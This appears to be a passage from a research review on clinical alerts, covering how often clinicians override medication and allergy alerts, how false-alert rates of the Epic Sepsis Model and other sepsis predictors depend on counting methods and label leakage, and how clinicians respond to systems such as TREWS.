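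AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarises a study by Edrees and colleagues in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*. Clinicians overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. For high-priority interactions, clinicians overrode 87% of alerts, and reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. Hospitals tend to reserve the high-priority label for drugs that doctors should almost never combine, so the criteria may leave few acceptable reasons for an override.

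The share of overrides judged appropriate also varies by type of alert. In the studies covered by Poly and colleagues, reviewers judged 63% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, but only 14% to 57% of overrides of alerts about drugs that are risky for older people. A hospital with many allergy alerts could therefore have a lower share of inappropriate overrides than another hospital, even if doctors at both respond to each type of alert in the same way.

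### Harm after overrides

The best evidence on harm comes from a prospective study by Adrian Wong and colleagues, published in 2018. They followed adults in six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017, judged whether overrides of several types of medication alert were appropriate, and looked for adverse drug events (harm caused by a drug). Potential and definite adverse drug events were six times as likely after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one, according to a summary by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals.

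In this study as well, the share of overrides that reviewers found appropriate varied widely by alert type. It was 82% for interaction alerts and 83% for allergy alerts, but only 44% for dose alerts. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018), a separate study of intensive care patients over most of the same months, reported 89% for dose alerts. That study looked specifically at alerts about high doses, so the two figures may describe different alerts.

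The sixfold difference is in potential events, which could have caused harm whether or not they did, so inappropriate overrides didn't necessarily injure six times as many patients. Because the comparison is between two kinds of override, it also doesn't show how many events clinicians would have prevented by following the alerts. The criteria for inappropriate overrides probably select patients at higher risk. If an override counts as inappropriate partly because the patient's kidneys are failing, that patient is more likely to come to harm whatever the doctor does about the alert. Reviewers who know that a patient was harmed may also judge the override more severely.

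Poly and colleagues found five studies that had looked at adverse drug events, and list an increase after inappropriate overrides in all five, although Wong's group carried out three of them. One of those three, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. Most overrides were appropriate, and the researchers identified only seven adverse drug events in their sample. Edrees and colleagues found far more, at 5.1 per 100 overrides.

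If overriding alerts does much harm, giving clinicians alerts should help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, looked for trials and prospective studies that compared care with and without interaction alerts. They found only eight, with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that a clinician would change a prescription (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). They did not clearly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 0.56 to 1.34), but the interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit as well as some harm.

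A broader 2025 review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, is more favourable. Prescribing improved in 58 of its 69 studies, and patient outcomes improved in seven of the few that measured them. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the broader one covers many kinds of alert and interaction alerts were among the weakest, with better prescribing in only five of ten studies. Most of its evidence also comes from comparing prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, so other changes could explain some of the improvement. Prescribing improved in eight of the 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies.

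Holbrook and colleagues' result may mean that most interaction alerts concern risks clinicians already manage, so overriding them does patients little harm. It may instead mean that the alerts would prevent harm if clinicians didn't override most of them. The trials can't distinguish between these explanations because clinicians in them were mostly free to override alerts.

Some overrides protect the patient, even when the alert concerns a dangerous pair of drugs. One trial in the broader review tested an alert that made it very hard to order trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin. Prescribing changed as intended, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others stopped warfarin by accident, and the researchers ended the trial early.

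### Whether a high override rate shows fatigue

Researchers often treat override rates as a sign of alert fatigue, but few explain what rate would show it. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for clinicians and found only one that stated a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review measured fatigue by the number of alerts, which assumes the link between the two that researchers want to test. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

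Ray and colleagues suggest comparing types of alert. Clinicians who have stopped reading alerts because of fatigue should override all types at about the same rate, so the most useful type would have the most inappropriate overrides. If clinicians override some types much more than others, they are still telling alerts apart. Inappropriate overrides would then suggest misjudgement, or an alert design that hides how serious the risk is.

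Fatigue and misjudgement need different remedies. A hospital might reduce fatigue by making its alerts more specific so that fewer appear. If clinicians are instead misjudging the risk, this could do little good and might remove alerts that patients need. Making the severity of the risk clearer could help more.

Their example is a 2014 outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues. According to the trade publication HealthExec, clinicians in the study received 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders and overrode 82,889 of them, or 53%. The first two columns below come from Poly and colleagues. The last column is their product, which estimates the share of all alerts that clinicians wrongly overrode, assuming that the overrides the reviewers checked were typical.

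| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged inappropriate | All alerts inappropriately overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 88% | 69% |
| Allergy | 77% | 8% | 6% |
| Two interacting drug classes | 70% | 31% | 22% |
| Two interacting drugs | 60% | 88% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 18% | 5% |
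| Drug interacting with a class | 24% | 12% | 3% |

Ray and colleagues point out that interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, and they take this as a sign of selective misjudgement. Override rates ranged from 24% to 85% across alert types, which does suggest that clinicians were distinguishing between them. But kidney alerts had an equally high share of inappropriate overrides, and clinicians overrode 78% of them. They overrode allergy alerts at almost the same rate, although reviewers judged most allergy overrides appropriate and most kidney overrides inappropriate. Clinicians who weighed each alert carefully should have treated those two types very differently. The data therefore give some support to each explanation.

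The Alabama allergy alerts allow a stricter test, because they are all of one type but vary in seriousness and relevance. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. They overrode 98.7% of alerts where the prescribed drug was itself on the patient's allergy list, and between 98.7% and 99% of alerts where it was only related to a listed drug. Such uniform rates suggest fatigue, by Ray and colleagues' reasoning.

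Most of these overrides may still have been correct. Only 9.7% of the alerts were exact matches, and in 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before. In 52%, the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy, which suggests the patient could tolerate it. Masud and colleagues think the hospital might be able to safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts.

But if prescribers were relying on this history, they should have overridden fewer alerts when there was none. They overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients with no record of receiving the drug, compared with 98.9% for patients who had received it. Some patients with no record may have taken the drug at another hospital, and a doctor can ask them about that. Even so, such a small difference makes it seem unlikely that prescribers read the alerts carefully. Masud and colleagues raise the possibility of "automatism",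 in which overriding becomes a habit.

Emergency doctors seem to have been more selective. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, they overrode 57% of alerts for the sickest patients and 69% for the least sick. Senior doctors (faculty) overrode 56%, and residents, who are still in training, overrode 64%. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Residents received about 90% of the alerts, so overload could explain their higher rate, but so could inexperience or the kinds of orders they enter.

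A weakness in Ray and colleagues' test is that fatigue can be selective. If most kidney alerts at a hospital are useless, doctors may learn to dismiss them without reading them, while still reading alerts about duplicate drugs. They would then miss the few kidney alerts that matter. This would be alert fatigue, even though override rates would differ sharply between alert types. The students in the chemical plant experiments were similarly selective when they were busy.

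Similar override rates across alert types don't prove fatigue, since all the alerts may be equally useless. Comparing rates is most informative when reviewers also know which alerts deserved a response. If clinicians override useful and useless alerts equally often, they aren't telling them apart, though fatigue may not be the reason.

To separate fatigue from other causes, Ray and colleagues would look for a sustained, statistically significant fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. The working definition of alert fatigue is based on the same measure, without the significance requirement. To validate the measure, researchers would check whether such falls tend to follow increases in the number of alerts or in the share that are irrelevant, and whether they occur alongside overload, distrust or desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues' study of reminders tested some of those links,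 but it measured acceptance rates instead of appropriate responses.

Override rates alone don't measure how often clinicians are wrong to override alerts, even when tracked over many years. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites work by Topaz and colleagues in which the override rate for allergy alerts averaged 86.3% and rose over time. Doctors may have been growing tired of the alerts, but the rate would also rise if the software produced more useless alerts and doctors correctly dismissed them.

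The rate of appropriate responses can also mislead if researchers pool all alerts. Suppose doctors receive 1,000 alerts a month, of which 100 are useful. They correctly dismiss the 900 useless ones and act on 50 of the useful ones, so 95% of their responses are appropriate. The hospital then adds 1,000 useless alerts a month. Doctors dismiss all of these, but now act on only 30 of the useful ones. The appropriate response rate rises to 96.5% (1,930 out of 2,000), even though doctors are missing more of the alerts that matter. To catch this, researchers would have to adjust for the mix of alerts or, more simply, track responses to useful alerts separately, which would show the fall from 50% to 30%.

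A clean baseline is also hard to get. Many hospitals have used medication alerts for years, and doctors who were already overriding nearly all of them when measurement began would show little further decline. A hospital could get a better baseline when it introduces a new system or hires new doctors, though new doctors may bring habits from their last hospital. Reviewers would also have to judge samples of charts repeatedly under the same criteria, since a change in the share of overrides judged appropriate as large as the one between 12% and 68% would hide any effect of fatigue.

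## How many false alerts do sepsis prediction models raise?

Sepsis models can raise false alerts because they predict an event that may never happen. Most useless medication alerts, by contrast, correctly apply a rule that doesn't matter for the patient. Much of the evidence on sepsis models comes from the two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model. Estimates for the newer version alone range from about three to nearly 70 false alerts for each true one, depending on the hospital and, even more, on how researchers count.

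### The first Epic model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements from a patient's record to produce a score. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

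The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Sepsis occurred in 843 of these, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 33%, compared with the roughly 18% that would have been caught by flagging the same number of patients at random.

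Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold. It said this threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while physicians and nurses would need a higher one for fewer false positives.

The researchers used a realistic alert threshold, a score of 6. Epic suggested a range of 5 to 8, and Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Michigan Medicine used a score of 6 for its real alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. No threshold can make up for poor ranking, and the model's AUROC, which measures how well the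 scores rank patients, was only 0.63, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. An alert could have helped these patients most, but they accounted for only one in 38 of the hospitalisations flagged.

The other dispute was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies. Singh argued that Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them, though he did not call Epic's analysis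 wrong.

### The second version

Version 1 also performed poorly in later tests. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and pointed to the 2026 validation of version 2 by Wong and colleagues. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

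Version 2 combines many small decision trees, and a health system can train it further on its own patients. Wong and colleagues collected data on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four US health systems that had just switched to it. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The resulting thresholds were quite different.

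The last row of the table below is estimated from the base rate, the sensitivity and the PPV. It counts each patient once per encounter, no matter how often the score crossed the threshold.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
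| Patients wrongly flagged per 10,000 encounters | about 1,600 | about 1,100 | about 600 | about 400 |

MetroHealth, a safety net hospital in Cleveland, had a lower PPV than Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. But it had the best AUROC and the fewest false alerts. Oregon's staff would have had to rule out sepsis in almost three times as many patients as MetroHealth's staff.

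Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients. At the same 60% sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of 7% to 14% and an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. Some of the improvement may come from local training, since all four health systems had adjusted version 2 to their own patients.

These figures may still somewhat overstate the model's performance. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count result yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was highest, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. The model was also live during the study, so its alerts may have prompted staff to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the sepsis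 definition the researchers used, so some false alerts could have been counted as true ones. However, sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, two referral centres with many complicated cases. Version 1 had shown the same pattern in a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood results whether or not they have sepsis, so it is hard to tell which of them have it.

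In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found a similar gradient within one health system. They ran a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

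The study covered 198,494 encounters over five and a half months. At a threshold of 9, which balanced sensitivity against specificity, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. The positive predictive value was 11.4%, so clinicians would have to evaluate 8.7 flagged encounters to find each true case. The model would flag about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 220 would not have sepsis.

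Restricting the model to patients with a higher base rate of sepsis raised the PPV, but alerts remained common. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis. The best-balanced threshold for this group was 18, which gave a PPV of 19.5% and flagged 36% of them. Dutta and colleagues also found that no threshold brought the PPV above 50%, even at scores that very few patients reached, so a hospital using this model cannot make most alerts true just by raising the threshold.

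The definition of sepsis made a large difference here too. The figures above use Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires signs of a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Epic trained the model on this definition. Sepsis-3 was met in 2.9% of encounters, compared with 2.0% for a definition designed for public health surveillance and 1.2% for one from the rules for US hospital quality reporting. The PPV was 5.9% with the surveillance definition and 6.8% with the quality-reporting one. The AUROC was highest for the quality-reporting definition, at 0.94, but fewer patients met it, so more of the alerts counted as false.

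### Counting patients and counting scores

All of these PPVs count each patient once per encounter, but the median patient at Michigan received 93 scores before sepsis or discharge. Researchers can instead treat each score as a separate prediction and check whether sepsis followed within a set time, called the horizon.

Suppose a hospital scores two patients every hour and uses an eight-hour horizon. Patient A never develops sepsis but has a score above the threshold for 10 hours. Patient B develops sepsis after 40 hours in hospital. B's score is above the threshold for six hours on the first day and again for the four hours before sepsis begins.

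Counted per patient, the PPV is 50%, because the model flagged one patient with sepsis and one without. Counted per prediction, the PPV is 20%, because only 4 of the 20 scores above the threshold are true alerts. All 10 of patient A's are false, and so are patient B's first six, because sepsis did not follow within eight hours. The change in counting method alone raises the number of false alerts for each true one from one to four.

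Tuttle and colleagues did both counts on the same 31,951 hospitalisations, using a threshold of 25. For the per-patient count, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never had sepsis. The PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC was 0.86.

The per-prediction count started two hours after admission. Every hour, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The PPV fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC fell to 0.62.

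Several things contribute to this gap. As in the example, a patient who stays above the threshold for hours without getting sepsis adds many false alerts to one count but only one to the per-patient count. The per-patient count also excludes high scores that a patient with sepsis had more than eight hours before it began. Patients without sepsis went home after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. A short stay gives a patient few chances to cross the threshold by accident, which makes the model look better when researchers use only each patient's highest score.

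Almost three-quarters of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours of the stay, and the PPV dropped sharply soon after admission. The 4% is an average over all hours, including many later ones when sepsis rarely began, so alerts soon after arrival are correct more than 4% of the time.

Results from the four health systems help show which of these differences matters most. The next table gives the number needed to evaluate at each site. The first row counts each flagged patient once and is calculated from the PPVs in the previous table. The other rows count every score above the threshold.

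| What counts as a true alert | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patient develops sepsis later in the stay | 7.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| High score, sepsis later in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| High score, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| High score, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

At three of the four sites, counting every score instead of every patient made little difference to the number of false alerts per true alert, as long as an alert counted as true if sepsis began at any later time in the stay. Patients with sepsis also had many high scores, which offset the repeated false ones. The number rose steeply only when sepsis had to begin soon after the alert, so this time limit accounts for most of the gap at these sites.

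The odds calculation from the first section shows why a deadline has such a large effect. At Michigan, an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 3.5 in the per-patient count and by about 6 in the four-hour count, so by this measure a high score was more informative about the next four hours than about the whole stay. But 4.1% of patients developed sepsis at some point, while only about 0.2% of scores came within four hours of its onset. Because this base rate was so much lower, a smaller share of alerts were correct in the four-hour count despite the larger multiplier.

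*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 on 145,885 encounters in two Houston emergency departments. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of them. In 2,253 of the encounters with an alert, the patient had sepsis at some point, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 31.4%. Sepsis began within six hours after the alert in only 550, a PPV of 7.6%.

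The right count for a hospital to use depends on what staff do with the alert. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* that a per-patient PPV is the share of patients who ever cross the threshold who have sepsis. That is useful if staff respond once per stay, such as by adding the patient to a watchlist. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor needs to know how likely sepsis is in the next few hours, which only the per-prediction figure provides.

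A short horizon can be too strict, since an alert six hours before sepsis could still be useful but counts as false with a four-hour limit. The whole-stay count can be too lenient, because it includes alerts that come days before sepsis. At Oregon, a quarter of the patients whom the model correctly flagged had their first alert more than 81 hours before sepsis began. A doctor who examined such a patient right after the alert might have found no sign of infection, yet the alert counts as true in the per-patient PPV.

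Per-patient results can also make a model look worse than it is. Do and colleagues applied a different sepsis model, trained on US intensive care data, to 40,132 stays at a Berlin hospital. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer records, and so more chances of a high score, than patients with sepsis, whose records ended at onset. When the researchers shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match, the per-patient AUROC rose by 0.08. Per-patient AUROCs from two studies may therefore not be comparable if their patients' lengths of stay differ.

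With silencing, staff see between one alert per flagged patient and one per high score. At a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases in Berlin, the model produced 0.55 alarms an hour before silencing, or about 13 a day, for each patient without sepsis.

### Alerts about sepsis that clinicians already suspect

A true alert can be useless if staff have already started treatment, and it can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's inputs contain information about the answer it is supposed to predict.

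Kamran and colleagues measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from such information. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, they calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time with fewer of its scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis) as a sign that clinicians had recognised the problem.

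| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With only the earliest scores, the PPV was about the same as the base rate, so a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient. The AUROC depended heavily on when researchers stopped counting scores, and Epic had dated sepsis from the clinician's response, which helps explain the dispute over Epic's original figures.

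The model's accuracy fell most when the researchers excluded scores from after clinicians ordered a blood culture, and least when they excluded scores from after clinicians ordered fluids. Co-author Jenna Wiens says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) that the team suspects some of the model's data reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

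Leakage is probably only part of the explanation, because any model has less data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used information such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference between the two drops roughly indicates how much Epic's model depended on clinicians' behaviour.

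In Houston, half of the version 1 alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. Ostermayer and colleagues counted these late alerts as true in their whole-encounter PPV of 31.4%. If they had not, the PPV would be about 16%.

Version 2 seems to depend much less on whether clinicians already suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The model flagged the cases it caught a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians did, depending on the site.

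Dutta and colleagues also found no drop in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. That could mean the model was detecting clinicians' early suspicion, but another measure, which reflects PPV across all thresholds, improved from 0.24 to 0.38. Both changes could happen if the remaining patients were sicker and more of them had sepsis, so the result is hard to interpret.

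None of these studies can fully separate the model's performance from clinicians' decisions, because those decisions are part of the definition of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3 as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient has a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If the model flags a patient with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats, the alert counts as false, even though this is the kind of case a hospital would most want it to find. These missed cases may make the published PPVs slightly too low, but the number of such patients is unknown.

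The definition also affects what counts as early. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres about eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median true alert from version 2 came 3.4 hours before that point in Dutta and colleagues' study, and 1.9 to 10.3 hours before it at the four health systems. Many alerts that researchers count as early would therefore have come after these clinicians wanted to start treatment. All the patients described in the survey had sepsis, though, and clinicians may be slower to recommend antibiotics on a ward where most patients don't have it.

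## Do clinicians act on sepsis alerts, and do patients benefit?

A sepsis alert can help a patient only if it leads someone to start treatment sooner than they would have otherwise. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), most systems either have reported response rates of only 6% to 45% or need dedicated staff to handle the alerts. A well-studied exception is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis model used at five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C. area.

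### How clinicians responded to TREWS

The TREWS team set the alert threshold at each hospital to catch 80% of past sepsis cases. When a patient's score reaches the threshold, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. There is no pop-up, and the clinician can keep working without responding. Clicking the icon opens a page that shows why the alert appeared and which sepsis treatments the patient has had. The clinician can then enter whether they believe the patient has sepsis now. A nurse can screen the alert first and pass it on.

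Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, analysed two years of clinicians' responses to its alerts, up to March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital encounters and flagged 31,591 (6.7%). By the researchers' criteria, 9,805 patients had sepsis, and TREWS flagged 8,033 of them (a sensitivity of 82%). Roughly one in four flagged patients therefore had sepsis (a PPV of about 25%).

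Physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) entered an evaluation for 89% of flagged patients. They did so within one hour for 53% and within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated and dismissed the alert for the rest.

These clinicians distinguished true alerts from false ones, unlike the Alabama prescribers who overrode nearly every allergy alert. They confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated on patients with sepsis. Judging from the published counts, they also confirmed about a quarter of those on patients without it, so about half of the patients whose alerts they confirmed did not meet the researchers' criteria for sepsis. Some of these confirmations were probably mistakes, but in other cases doctors may have treated an infection before the patient's organs began to fail.

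The alert burden was low. TREWS flagged about 13 patients per hospital per day, counting only the days each hospital took part in the study. The 1,965 clinicians who used the evaluation page each evaluated an average of about 14 flagged patients over the whole study period, whereas the New York primary care clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. Henry and colleagues suggest that the low burden and relatively high PPV help explain the response rate.

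Interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals suggest other reasons. All preferred TREWS to the rule-based pop-up it had replaced, which kept reappearing for the same patient after the diagnosis was clear. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it prompted for another lactate test every time the chart was open. Few understood how TREWS worked, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits, but this did not put them off.

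Clinicians cared about being able to check an alert at the bedside. After hearing from them, the developers held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Waiting shortens the warning time, but Henry, Kornfield and colleagues think it made doctors more willing to trust the alerts. The students in the chemical plant experiments also kept responding to unreliable alarms when they had a quick way to check them.

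### Which alerts clinicians answered late or dismissed

A TREWS study of late responses included 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Clinicians evaluated 3,035 of these patients (80%) within three hours. They were less likely to evaluate a patient within that time if the unit had received many TREWS alerts in the previous 24 hours. The number of patients the unit had recently admitted made no clear difference.

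Ancker and colleagues found something similar in primary care, where acceptance fell as the number of reminders per visit rose, but not as the number of patients rose. Both results fit the overload explanation. However, a hospital unit with many sepsis alerts probably also has many very sick patients, and a count of admissions doesn't measure the extra time they need.

Two characteristics of the clinician had the strongest associations with timely evaluation. Clinicians in emergency departments were 22% more likely than others to evaluate an alert in time, and so were clinicians who had recently evaluated another alert. The second association is weak evidence against rapid desensitisation to TREWS, which should have made recent users less likely to respond. The evidence is only weak because clinicians who like a tool also use it more often.

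The researchers then examined dismissals among 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians had evaluated within three hours. These patients all went on to receive antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or left for hospice or another hospital. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of the alerts (29%).

These dismissals are the closest the study comes to a count of inappropriate overrides, but nobody reviewed the charts to judge each decision. A doctor may have been right that the patient did not have sepsis yet. All 2,463 patients received antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert because the researchers excluded everyone else. The count therefore includes 712 patients who were treated within a day despite the dismissal, but leaves out any who waited longer, whom a wrong dismissal would have harmed most.

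Clinicians dismissed more alerts between 3pm and 7am than during the day, even after adjustment for differences between patients. Henry and colleagues suggest that emergency departments get busier towards the evening, and that dismissing an alert may seem quicker than confirming it and completing the documentation. In the plant experiments, people also ignored unreliable alarms more often when they had extra work. Night shifts may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer senior doctors.

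Doctors were also more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who were younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis or were severely ill in general. Dismissing alerts for patients without typical symptoms is a particular problem, because those are the patients in whom doctors are most likely to overlook sepsis and an alert could help most.

### Response rates at other hospitals

Some hospitals report response rates as high as those for TREWS. Nurses in San Diego chose an answer for about 94% of COMPOSER alerts, and in about 55% of cases they said they would notify a physician. The response rate stayed steady over the five months that Boussina and colleagues studied, though that is a short time to detect alert fatigue.

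*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports on SCREEN, a randomised trial in Saudi Arabia of the qSOFA alert from the first section. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients and physicians for 72%, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews. Staff had training in how to respond, and NEJM Clinician notes that the hospitals expected them to acknowledge and document each alert.

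A Yale speaker gave a much lower figure in a talk reported in AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*. She said the Epic Sepsis Model had fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, or about 460 times a day, and that staff had acknowledged only 13% of the alerts. AgileMD sells eCART, the score that Yale adopted instead, so it has an interest in the comparison between the two. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives the same percentage for one major health system in 2023, citing a comparison of early warning scores.

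| System | What counted as a response | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER, San Diego | Nurse chose one of three answers | 94% of alerts |
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | Clinician entered an evaluation | 89% of flagged patients |
| qSOFA alert, SCREEN trial | Nurse acknowledged an alert | 73% of flagged patients |
| Epic Sepsis Model, Yale | Staff acknowledged the alert | 13% of alerts |

The SCREEN and Yale rates are not directly comparable. Flagged patients in the SCREEN trial set off a median of three alerts each, and the trial may have counted a patient toward its rate if staff acknowledged only one. If the Yale figure includes every repeat alert, it would look worse even if staff had responded to most patients. Staff can also acknowledge an alert and do little else. In SCREEN, only 14% of flagged patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, although the alert recommended considering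 one.

Surveys give some idea of why clinicians ignore these alerts. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) surveyed trainee doctors at a Penn State hospital about a rule-based alert that popped up whenever they opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Of the 80 respondents who knew the alert, 78% found it unhelpful and 63% said that excessive alerts caused fatigue. Only nine had ever used the treatment tool that the alert linked to. Many complained of alerts for patients who clearly did not have sepsis or were already being treated, and 45% did not know how to suppress the alert.

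Only 92 of the 673 trainees answered the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But similar complaints have led some hospitals to switch alerts off. According to EHRIntelligence, the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses said there were too many.

### Comparing patients by how clinicians responded

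In the TREWS study, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the clinician dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00 hours).

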